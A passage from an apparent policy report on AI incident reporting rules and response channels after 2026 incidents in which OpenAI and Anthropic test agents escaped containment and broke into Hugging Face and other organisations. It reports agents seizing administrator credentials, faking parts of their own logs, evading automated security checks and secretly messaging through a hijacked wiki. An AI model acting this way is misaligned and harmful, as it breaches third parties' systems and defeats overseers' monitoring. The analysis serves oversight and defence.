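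New York's 72-hour limit is much shorter than California's 15 days, which run from discovery, but it may start later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a memo in which Hochul described the period as running from "having made or reached the determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred. If the New York rule works as Hochul described it, a company that spends three weeks deciding whether its model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" could still report on time in the fourth week. The SEC's rule for listed companies has the same weakness.

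### Deadlines after 20 July

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on Monday 20 July 2026. The table uses that date as the moment of awareness and counts calendar days from it.

| Rule | Window | Would have closed | Did the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date | Probably, but OpenAI could have disputed it |
| Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Saturday 25 July | Probably, as a voluntary commitment |
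| Code of Practice, harm to property | 15 days | Tuesday 4 August | Probably not, without physical damage |
| Article 73 | 15 days | Tuesday 4 August | No |
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | Tuesday 21 July | No |
| SB 53, ordinary report | 15 days | Tuesday 4 August | No, according to state officials |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Thursday 23 July | No, not yet in force |
| SB 315 | 72 hours | Thursday 23 July | No, not yet in force |

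OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July, before nearly all of these dates. A report required by law might have added detail and given officials a basis for further questions, but it would not have made the incident known much sooner.

The Code's five-day deadline would have fallen earlier if counted from an earlier moment of awareness. OpenAI discovered on 19 July that agents were attacking its own research systems. If that was already a reportable breach, the report was due by 24 July. On 27 June, its on-call staff knew that agents were moving through the network via a package server. From that date, the deadline would have been 2 July, nine days before the agents first took data from Hugging Face. It's doubtful that what the staff knew in June amounted to a serious breach under the Code. But 27 June is the only one of these dates on which a prompt report might have led someone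 to stop the test.

Neither the AI Act's two articles nor SB 53 requires a developer to tell the organisation its agent broke into. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Australian Medicare break-in by 12 August, so a report under the Code's five-day limit would have been due by 17 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia more than three weeks after that deadline. The report would have gone to EU regulators in Brussels, and LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it sent one.

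### Does the AI Act cover a model that attacks?

Hugging Face suffered a theft of data and credentials. Nobody was injured, and LawAI sees no sign that the break-in disrupted critical infrastructure or infringed fundamental rights seriously enough to require a report. Based on the Act's text alone, OpenAI had a fair argument that it didn't have to report the incident.

The case for a duty to report depends on the Commission's guidelines, and on whether a breach "related to the model" includes one that the model commits. LawAI argues that it does. The guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so the phrase evidently covers breaches by a model as well as breaches against one. The Code also requests a report whenever a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and lists cyberattacks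 among the risks that developers must control.

That reading seems right, since a system meant to warn regulators about dangerous models would be strange if it covered only attacks on those models. OpenAI's case may also satisfy a stricter reading, under which the breach must concern the developer's own infrastructure. Before and after the Hugging Face break-in, the agents were inside OpenAI's systems, where they gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

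The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stresses that the Act's duties apply once a developer places a model on the EU market. OpenAI never put the research model that did most of the damage on the market. LawAI answers this objection by pointing to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, two days before the agents first got data out of Hugging Face. If Sol brought the incident within the Act, OpenAI could hardly have sent the "relevant information" while leaving out the research model.

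This argument is clever and fairly persuasive, but it depends on a coincidence. It would not apply if agents running only the research model had done the same things to Hugging Face, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same.

### The exemption for research

OpenAI and Anthropic can also cite the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, which developers run partly to find dangerous abilities before release. A broad reading of the exemption would serve its purpose, which was to protect that work from regulation.

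The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Nobody at OpenAI intended a real-world test, but the agents ended up on real servers, and the text doesn't clearly cover a laboratory test that becomes a real-world one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

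The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for safety, had earlier concluded that internal models are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act, and set out four readings of the Act that might include them. One would cover a developer that makes an internal system available for its own use in the EU. Under that reading, whether the Act covered OpenAI's research model could depend on whether the few employees who used it were in the EU.

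Uuk's position is more convincing for the period after an escape than before it. A company testing a model internally needs some freedom from product rules. Once the agent is on someone else's server, the reasons for that freedom no longer apply, because the risk has reached people who never agreed to be part of the research. But a court would have to find that distinction in a text whose drafters don't seem to have considered escaped agents.

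### OpenAI's notices to Brussels

OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* and LawAI both confirm this, but neither gives the date, so it's unclear whether the notice met the Code's deadline.

OpenAI has been inconsistent about what it reports. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI found that OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. During the spring, OpenAI agents also took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI did report this takeover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, even though the agents stole nothing and nobody had shown measurable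 harm.

On any reading of the definition, attempted theft looks closer to a serious breach than 18,000 posts on an abandoned website. OpenAI may have become more careful during the summer, or it may have felt more pressure over the wiki, which outside researchers discovered and the press covered. Either way, the company decided for itself what to report, and an uncertain definition makes that easier.

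Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received the wiki report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI acted "without undue delay". Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. Regnier also said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company intends to do.

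In October the AI Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Office also asked whether the agents had broken into any organisations in the EU.

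Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Fischer and Presta describe an investigation as already open, which seems premature.

If the cases go ahead, they may depend as much on risk assessment as on reporting. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could then examine why the agents got out without proving that OpenAI's notice was late. It would still have to overcome the research exemption.

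The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, including for incomplete answers to the Commission's questions. It has had this power only since 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the Code's five-day deadline, so OpenAI may argue that the Commission cannot fine it for anything OpenAI did in July.

### California's finding

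Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Three of the law's four categories were easy to rule out, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth, deception, is harder to rule out, and Arnold and Llerena were unsure about most of its parts when they went through them in July.

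The test was designed to measure the agents' hacking ability, not to see whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion for tests of deception probably doesn't apply. In July it was unclear whether the agents had used "deceptive techniques", because nobody outside OpenAI knew if they had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came on 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke, when Wijk and colleagues reported that some agents had faked parts of their own logs. According to The Next Web's account of their review, agents also evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they made less effort to avoid humans.

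The last and most difficult part is that the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased" risk of an incident with more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in was too far removed from a disaster of that size. One could reply that such a disaster might begin in much the same way, with about 700 agents breaking into another company together and nobody at their developer noticing. Neither side could prove its case, and a developer deciding whether to file a report would have a strong incentive to prefer Arnold and Llerena's view.

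It is also unclear from public information, according to LawAI, whether OpenAI trained the research model with more than 10^26 operations. If neither that model nor Sol exceeded this threshold, SB 53 would not have required a report, whatever the agents did.

Snow's conclusion was therefore reasonable on 10 August, but it rested on less evidence than OpenAI had. The later findings make it look less certain, though they don't clearly reverse it. If OpenAI discovered the faked logs only during the August review, the 15 days could run from that discovery instead of from 20 July. State officials could have waited for the two reports, which were due within weeks, before announcing that no duty applied.

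### Sparing regulators, or leaving them uninformed

Narrow definitions have defenders. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a security problem. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that the law leaves room for experiment because it focuses on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones.

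This argument has some force because there may have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer. An emergency office that also handles wildfires and earthquakes could easily miss a dangerous case among a thousand reports of agents opening the wrong webpage.

But the present threshold excludes much more than trivial cases. Fischer and Presta concluded on 30 November that no breakout so far had clearly met the threshold that California, New York and Illinois share. That includes the Hugging Face attack, the year's best-known AI incident, which led to inquiries in several states, demands from Congress and requests from Brussels.

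Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that the law doesn't require a report until the developer has established the danger. Officials need reports most before that, when they don't yet know how dangerous something is. And if an AI system killed 50 people or destroyed a billion dollars' worth of property, the government would hear about it even if the developer didn't report it.

A narrower definition also saves companies little work. A report under SB 53 takes four short answers, much less work than the public accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to write. A wider definition would mainly burden the officials who read the reports, which is a better reason to sort reports by severity when they arrive than to require fewer of them.

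State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, but Newsom's position has also changed. His office maintains that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) he told officials to propose a revised definition.

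The number of reports California has received is still unknown. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If companies have applied the definition as Snow did, the first summary could leave out every break-in of the summer of 2026.

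## Which officials take the report, and how are they reached?

A law can name the office that should receive a report without ensuring that anyone there reads it in time. In the United States, the federal part of the reporting system was still unfinished in early December 2026. A developer whose agent had broken into a haulage firm could reasonably have written to the White House, three federal agencies and the state of California, and still not have told the firm.

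### A demand without a statute

On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an executive order on AI and an accord with leading developers. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord endorses outside auditors and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats and against unintended actions by AI models. The companies involved include Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

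Trump assigned a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry it out and named its four leaders on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and Emil Michael, a senior defence official. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority.

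Five days later, on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents, the Force nevertheless stated that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Anthropic had told the State Department about the visa applications only the day before. The Force called disclosure and repair a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Its leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late notice, inadequate repairs or a failure to take responsibility, in a message quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

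A company that ignored the demand would probably not have broken any federal law, but it would still have had reasons to comply. The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, and Eastland notes that the agency raised the threat of legal action over product safety days after the accord. That pressure may be enough to persuade a company that wants government contracts, but it's likely to have less effect on a small testing firm or a foreign developer.

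### What came of Michael's task

The demand came before the Force had a process for receiving reports. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force asked Michael to design one that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The Force also adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle advanced AI. The Force's recommendations will reportedly cover how companies report incidents and how Washington responds, according to *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026).

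The Force met again on 12 November. Michael described progress on national standards for developers, which would cover reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. Members discussed possible approaches but adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters. Companies may therefore have to wait until February for a settled procedure, although the White House has expected immediate disclosure since October.

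At the same meeting, officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, because the existing standards might discourage companies from sharing information. Eastland describes this as an incentive for AI developers to report. According to Reuters, the aim was to let operators in banking, energy and emergency services disclose attacks without worrying about legal consequences.

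The Force may have meant both groups, but a bank that reports an attack is usually the victim, while a developer that reports its own agent may have caused the damage. Leniency for developers trades some accountability for earlier reports. That may be reasonable, since developers found many of the 2026 incidents in logs that nobody else could read. But federal agencies can relax only their own enforcement, so the haulage firm could still sue and a state attorney general could still issue a subpoena.

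Companies also have to consider the Justice Department, which created an AI task force in early November to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The task force is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, so a developer's lawyers will want to know whether a candid report to the Force could reach prosecutors. Until the Force gives a clear answer, the lawyers will probably advise sending as little as possible.

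### The ten federal practices

NIST, the NSA and CISA published the most detailed advice for developers, a set of ten voluntary practices, the day after the Force's first meeting. The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

The first practice covers technical controls. Companies should give an agent only the access its task requires and state the task's limits in the agent's instructions. They should route any network access through a monitored gateway and, where possible, allow connections only to approved addresses. They should also expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. A list of approved addresses might have prevented the Anthropic break-ins that followed a misunderstanding about internet access, because the agents couldn't have reached the real companies' servers.

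In the second practice, which covers people and procedures, NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to agree in advance on what counts as an incident or near miss, score its severity, run drills, open a channel for reports from outside and work with independent auditors. The agencies have left the severity scores for future work, but they accept that some of the practices may apply only to more severe incidents. Two companies could therefore score the same break-in differently, and one could conclude that it needn't notify anybody.

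The next five practices cover monitoring for unexpected activity, checking and securing the monitors, collecting evidence, shutting the activity down, and strengthening containment before work resumes. Hoefer adds that companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. The requirement to check containment before restarting addresses OpenAI's mistake in early July, when its agents got out again soon after testing resumed.

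The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly.

### Who should hear first

The inbound channel in the second practice is meant for reports of control incidents and information from affected third parties. Suppose an administrator at the haulage firm finds an unfamiliar login and suspects an AI company. A customer support form may require an account number, which the firm doesn't have. A programme that pays researchers for finding software flaws would be set up for reports of flaws in the developer's products. The administrator needs to reach somebody who can search the agents' logs for a network address and a time, and stop an agent if there is a match.

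The developer should also exchange information with affected parties, not just notify them, because the developer has the commands its agent ran and the victim has the files that changed. When OpenAI called Hugging Face about leaked credentials, Hugging Face supplied the information that connected their two investigations.

Hoefer describes channels companies can use to share information about incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. These cover much more than the state laws, because the federal definition of a control incident doesn't require deaths, injuries or any effect on an outsider. California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not require a report. It clearly calls for one under the federal practices, but a company may decline to send it.

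The three agencies could describe the category more consistently. In its announcement of the practices, NSA (2026) defines control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user’s intent". An agent that switches off its own monitor inside a sealed laboratory and does nothing else meets the definition in the guidance, but a reader of the NSA's announcement might not count it because nothing happened outside the laboratory. Companies should use the definition in the guidance, which is more precise and would bring in more early warnings.

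If an agent has reached someone else's system, CISA is probably the best federal agency to call first. It runs a 24-hour operations centre and regularly contacts companies that are under attack. NIST is better placed to study the failure afterwards, and the NSA is better placed to warn defence contractors and the operators of national security systems.

CISA, however, has lost a third of its staff, according to *The US agency that defends federal networks* (Constantin, 2026). When a contractor exposed government credentials on the code-hosting site GitHub, CISA had to write a response playbook during the incident. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November the agency gave staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and about CISA's ability to respond. Deciding this in advance should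 help a duty officer judge which night-time calls justify waking a director.

Public disclosure usually needs to come after the private calls, because it can alert attackers to a vulnerability that the victim hasn't fixed. Disclosure becomes more urgent when the developer cannot identify everyone affected. A public warning may have been the only way to reach some owners of the systems that ran Claude's malicious package.

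Companies still largely set their own rules for what to publish. In September OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A published standard makes a company's choices easier to criticise, but the company can still change the standard.

### Are the practices written for developers or victims?

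Ariel Parnes argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (December 2026) that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. He co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response services to organisations that suffer cyberattacks, so the company has an interest in the matter, but the order of the guidance gives him some support. Strengthening containment before a restart is the seventh practice and coordinating with affected parties is the eighth, so a team that worked through the list in order would restart its agents before calling the haulage firm.

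The agencies describe the practices as something to consult and apply throughout an incident, and they wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test agents. That choice makes sense because a victim cannot shut down an agent running on somebody else's computers. Victims also benefit from the practices on inbound reports and coordination, and they can use NIST's general guidance on responding to cyberattacks.

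Even so, Parnes has the stronger argument. The general guidance does not explain how a victim can get an agent's logs from a developer it has no contract with. NIST plans to update the guidance, but the new resources it is considering are for "incident readiness among model developers". The October practices are voluntary, so a victim cannot use them to insist on a prompt call or a copy of the logs. The agencies could easily help by moving a short warning to victims into the response stage, alongside the step of shutting down the agent.

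### Offices outside Washington

Developers that operate internationally have more offices to contact, and most of those offices do only part of the job.

| Recipient | What it takes from a developer | Is the report compulsory? | What it can do early on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes | Ask for more information |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Yes | Pass the report to other agencies |
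| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Cyber incidents | Mostly voluntary for AI developers | Advise victims and warn others |
| UK AI Security Institute | Information about model behaviour | Voluntary | Examine the model, if the developer gives access |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Cyber incidents | Mostly voluntary for foreign AI developers | Advise victims and alert government agencies |

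Under the AI Act, a developer may have to report a serious incident to national authorities as well as to the AI Office in Brussels. The Act doesn't oblige the AI Office to reply within a set time or help the victim, whereas under NIS2 national response teams are expected to answer quickly. If an agent breaks into a hospital in Lyon, the developer should therefore report to the AI Office as its regulator and also call the French cyber agency, which can help the hospital.

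California's SB 53 is unusual in requiring the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from members of the public as well as developers. An administrator at the haulage firm could file one, but the office must review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review the rest. It can pass developers' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The office also runs a state warning centre that takes calls at all hours, and a developer with an urgent case would be wise to phone as well as file the form.

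SB 53 also lets the office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's reporting rules if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose the federal route would then violate state law if it failed to follow the federal standard. If Michael's process turns out to be strict enough, California could make it enforceable without action by Congress.

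Britain divides the work between the National Cyber Security Centre and its AI institute. A developer whose agent is loose in a British company's network should call the Centre first, because the company needs help with its servers before anybody studies the model. The institute can then help judge whether the model might do it again.

The Australian Signals Directorate has a 24-hour cyber security hotline, which would have been a better channel than the inbox OpenAI used in September. A call would have reached a person within minutes, and that person could have found the right contact at Services Australia. OpenAI has since accepted that it should alert several parts of government, and the hotline would be a sensible place to start.

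### Warnings between companies

Before the first escapes, governments and companies had built channels for sharing warnings about attacks on AI. CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after two exercises with AI companies and other agencies. It gives companies checklists of what to send when they find an attack or a flaw, and explains how CISA will analyse and pass on the information. Sharing is voluntary. The playbook is mainly for attacks on AI systems, but a developer could use the same checklists to describe what its own agent had done.

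The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of an attack in the ways it specifies. EconoTimes reports that the law is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. Unless Congress extends it, companies will lose this protection just as the White House asks them to share more. The law probably covers a list of the network addresses an agent used, but it is less likely to cover an account of why the developer's safeguards failed, which is the part lawyers worry about most.

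The members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, have a separate arrangement for sharing information with each other. According to Chris Meserole's slides for the NIST workshop, they share information about flaws in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities such as advanced hacking. The Forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

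An escaped agent doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The flaw may be in another company's package server, while the threat comes from the model. Such warnings could still be valuable. Anthropic began searching its test records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. If OpenAI had told other developers in late June that its agents were using a package server to move through its network, Anthropic might have started several weeks earlier.

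Governments joined a similar effort in November, when six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, so an alert about another Gemini break-in would depend on a company outside the agreement. The promise may still help the governments that signed, particularly if they exchange phone numbers before an incident.

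### A contact that answers at 3 a.m.

Suppose an engineer discovers at 3 a.m. on a Sunday that an agent has got into the haulage firm's server. The developer's emergency list names its head of security, who is on a plane. The list should also name a deputy with the authority to tell an outsider what has happened. If the deputy can only leave messages for the head of security, the firm won't be told until the plane lands.

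The firm needs someone to answer urgent calls at any hour. A small firm cannot staff a desk all night, but it could pay a security company or an answering service to take the calls and wake a manager. Governments have less excuse for being unreachable. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, already requires each member country to have a contact with trained staff available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. That network supports criminal investigations, so it may not suit an incident that involves no crime, but it shows that countries can maintain such contacts for decades.

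The channel should also work when the company's own systems are down or an intruder may be reading them. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for part of the company's own security monitoring. Responders can't assume then that their email and chat are private, so they need phone numbers on paper and a messaging service with separate accounts. *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications* (Edwards, 2026) covers a related problem. It describes advice that CISA, the FBI and agencies in other countries issued in September on how service providers should communicate during outages.

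The haulage firm then has to decide whether to believe the call, because a stranger who claims to work for an AI company and urges the firm to change its passwords sounds much like a fraudster. The night manager should hang up and call back on a number from the developer's website or the national cyber agency, and shouldn't give out a password in either call. Developers can make this easier by publishing an emergency number and giving each case a reference that whoever answers can confirm. They also need to check the identity of people who call them, because a criminal could pose as a victim to obtain an agent's logs, which may contain stolen credentials.

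Contact lists go out of date when people change jobs, so somebody has to test them. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs exercises to check that national contacts for nuclear emergencies are available and respond. An AI developer could do the same by phoning its main contacts a few times a year, at night and without warning. West and Gologorsky make a similar case for realistic practice in government in *Train as you fight* (2026). To check that whoever answers can help, the test call should include a request that only a competent person can meet, such as finding which agent used a given network address at a given time.

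## What can cloud providers see, stop and tell?

If the haulage firm can't reach the developer at 3 a.m., it could try the company that owns the machines the AI runs on. The network address in the firm's logs probably belongs to a cloud provider, and anyone can look up which one.

How much a cloud provider can do depends on its role in the incident. It may rent the developer the computers used to train and test its models. It may sell the developer's model to its own customers, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic's Claude. Or it may host the system that the agent attacked. A large provider could have all three roles in one incident.

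| Position | What it normally sees | What it normally can't see | What it can do | Whom it can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord of the developer's computers | Account, bills, chips in use, where traffic goes | The agent's task and reasoning | Suspend the account, cut connections, keep its own logs | The developer; others only with consent or under a legal duty |
| Seller of the developer's model | Account, amount of use, and prompts if it records them | What the customer's software does with the answers | Revoke access keys, restrict or withdraw the model | Its customer, and the developer as far as contracts allow |
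| Host of the attacked system | Logins, changes to settings, traffic in and out | The inside of the customer's application, and who the intruder is | Isolate machines, disable stolen credentials, preserve disks | The victim, if the victim is its customer |

### The developer's landlord

Cloud providers know how much computing their customers use because they bill them for it. Egan and Heim (2023) explain in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that providers can count chip-hours and know the type of chip and how the chips are connected. Confidentiality terms normally stop providers from looking any further. Some also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to read the customer's data. From bills alone, a provider may struggle to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, let alone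 whether the job is a hacking test.

*TSGuard* (2025), which presents a tool for diagnosing faults in rented AI systems, points out that customers can't see all of the infrastructure and providers can't see the settings of the customers' jobs.

A cloud provider probably could not spot an escaped agent from its use of computing power. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers watching for unusual patterns, such as a model using a lot of computing power to find flaws in software, but doubts that they would stand out. Heavy use of that kind is normal in a developer's hacking test.

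Network traffic looks more promising, since a cloud provider could reasonably ask why a research machine was scanning thousands of outside targets, as happened in one of Anthropic's tests. Google Cloud's *Data incident response process*, updated in June 2026, describes software that analyses network traffic and links small, scattered signals across its infrastructure to find coordinated attacks. The software is mainly meant to protect customers' data, so it's unclear how well it would detect a customer's own agent attacking somebody else.

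Part of OpenAI's test environment ran on a public cloud. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, its agents took administrator control of a cluster of machines there and obtained credentials for its cloud identity service. They then created load balancers, which direct internet traffic, and these may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. To the cloud provider, this could have looked like a customer using valid credentials to change its own settings. The alert that day came from OpenAI's security tool, and OpenAI doesn't mention a warning from the provider.

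### Selling somebody else's model

A provider that sells a model also runs it, so it can record much more. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists what investigators need, including the prompt, the model's answer, the model's version and any tools it used. They need the original answer because the same prompt may produce a different one next time. In the earlier clinic example, this information would show whether the customer had ordered the theft of patient records or the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

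Many businesses buy models through a cloud provider partly for privacy. Amazon, for example, has told customers of Bedrock, its service for renting models, that the models' developers can't see their prompts. If a Claude agent misbehaves on Bedrock, Anthropic may have no record of it and would depend on Amazon or the customer to explain what happened.

The account holder may also not be the person using the account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who use stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense, with bills reaching hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a thief used the haulage firm's cloud account to attack the clinic, the provider's records would point to the haulage firm. The best clue might be a sudden jump in use, which the provider can see before the customer gets the bill.

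When a developer calls its provider for help, the provider's staff may be busy with a break-in to the provider's own systems. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) reports that at least nine such platforms disclosed security incidents in October, and three more in the first days of November.

When the problem is a single account, the cloud provider can revoke its access keys without affecting other customers. *AI Security Priorities* lists stronger steps for a fault in the model, such as isolating the servers that answer customers' requests and freezing the systems that customers use to adapt a model. The developer still has to repair the model. It also needs an up-to-date list of every cloud that sells the model, because switching off its own service may leave the copies on those clouds running.

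### Modal and the open application

Modal's part in the July incident shows that a cloud platform can be used in an attack without being breached itself. A Modal customer had left an application open without a login, and the application was built to run code submitted by anyone. OpenAI's agents took full control of the application's container (a walled-off space for running software) and attacked Hugging Face from there. According to OpenAI, the agents also used the container to query other services with leaked credentials and to send results out through public websites.

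Modal says that its isolation held and that the agents affected no other customer's work. It adds that applications accept unauthenticated traffic only if the customer allows it. It advises customers to require a login, accept connections only from approved addresses, restrict outgoing traffic and distrust any code that users submit.

Hugging Face's first technical account mentioned a third-party provider without naming it. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Reuters identified the provider as Modal. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face then quietly amended its post to make clear that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised. The correction mattered commercially, and a provider might understandably not volunteer that it had a part in such an incident.

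Modal's distinction is fair. If the agents had broken out of the customer's container, every other customer would have needed a warning. But Hugging Face was under attack from Modal's machines either way, and Modal didn't say in its statement when it first noticed the misuse. The misuse may have been hard to notice because the application was designed to run strangers' code.

A larger provider's procedures might not have covered the case either. Google Cloud defines a "data incident" as a breach of Google's own security that leads to the loss, alteration or exposure of customers' data. An agent that gets in through a customer's open application hasn't breached Google's security, so Google's promise to notify customers about data incidents doesn't seem to apply. Google might still act under its rules against abuse.

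### Who leads the response?

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. The provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the underlying services, and the customer protects what it puts on them, including its passwords, settings and applications. The division depends on the product, so a customer that rents a bare machine has more to protect than one that buys finished software.

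Shared responsibility works reasonably well for deciding who should have secured which part of a system, but it doesn't decide who gives the orders once an attacker is inside. SecureWorld's *Who Owns the Cloud Incident at 2 AM?* (2026) says that shared responsibility "is not an incident command chart". A customer's team can be responsible for isolating a machine but unable to do it because the only engineer with permission is asleep.

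Carnegie Endowment's *Incident Handling Procedures* finds no widely accepted standard for dividing the work, which providers and customers usually settle by contract. It cites a suggested division from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body:

- the provider leads if the trouble is in the platform beneath a hosted application;
- the customer leads if the trouble is in an application it has built on the provider's platform;
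- both lead if the trouble is in the platform layer of rented infrastructure, until they know whose side it started on.

Under this division, Modal's customer would have led the response to the misuse of its application, though it had left the application open and nothing suggests it had a security team on call. Joint leadership also has a weakness, because the first hours may pass before anyone knows where the trouble started.

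The AI version of the model is no clearer. The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers responsible for robust models and secure infrastructure, and customers responsible for controlling prompts and detecting incidents. It counts both model developers and the companies that host their models as "providers", so it doesn't specify whether Anthropic or Amazon should lead. Its sample table of roles makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, but all the roles belong to one organisation.

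Some evidence suggests that customers neglect this. SecureWorld summarises a June 2026 Government Accountability Office review of eight cloud systems at four federal agencies. The review found agencies that had not defined how they would coordinate a response with their providers and were not measuring response times. The sample is small, but these agencies had written guidance to follow, and many private companies have less guidance.

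SecureWorld proposes a table of nine urgent actions, such as revoking credentials and exporting logs. For each action, the customer records who decides, who carries it out, who can stand in, what the provider must do and how the action affects the evidence. A developer and its cloud provider should also agree on whose instructions the provider will follow. In July, OpenAI's agents held administrator credentials, so a request from an administrator's account might not have come from a person.

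### What happens when a provider suspends an account

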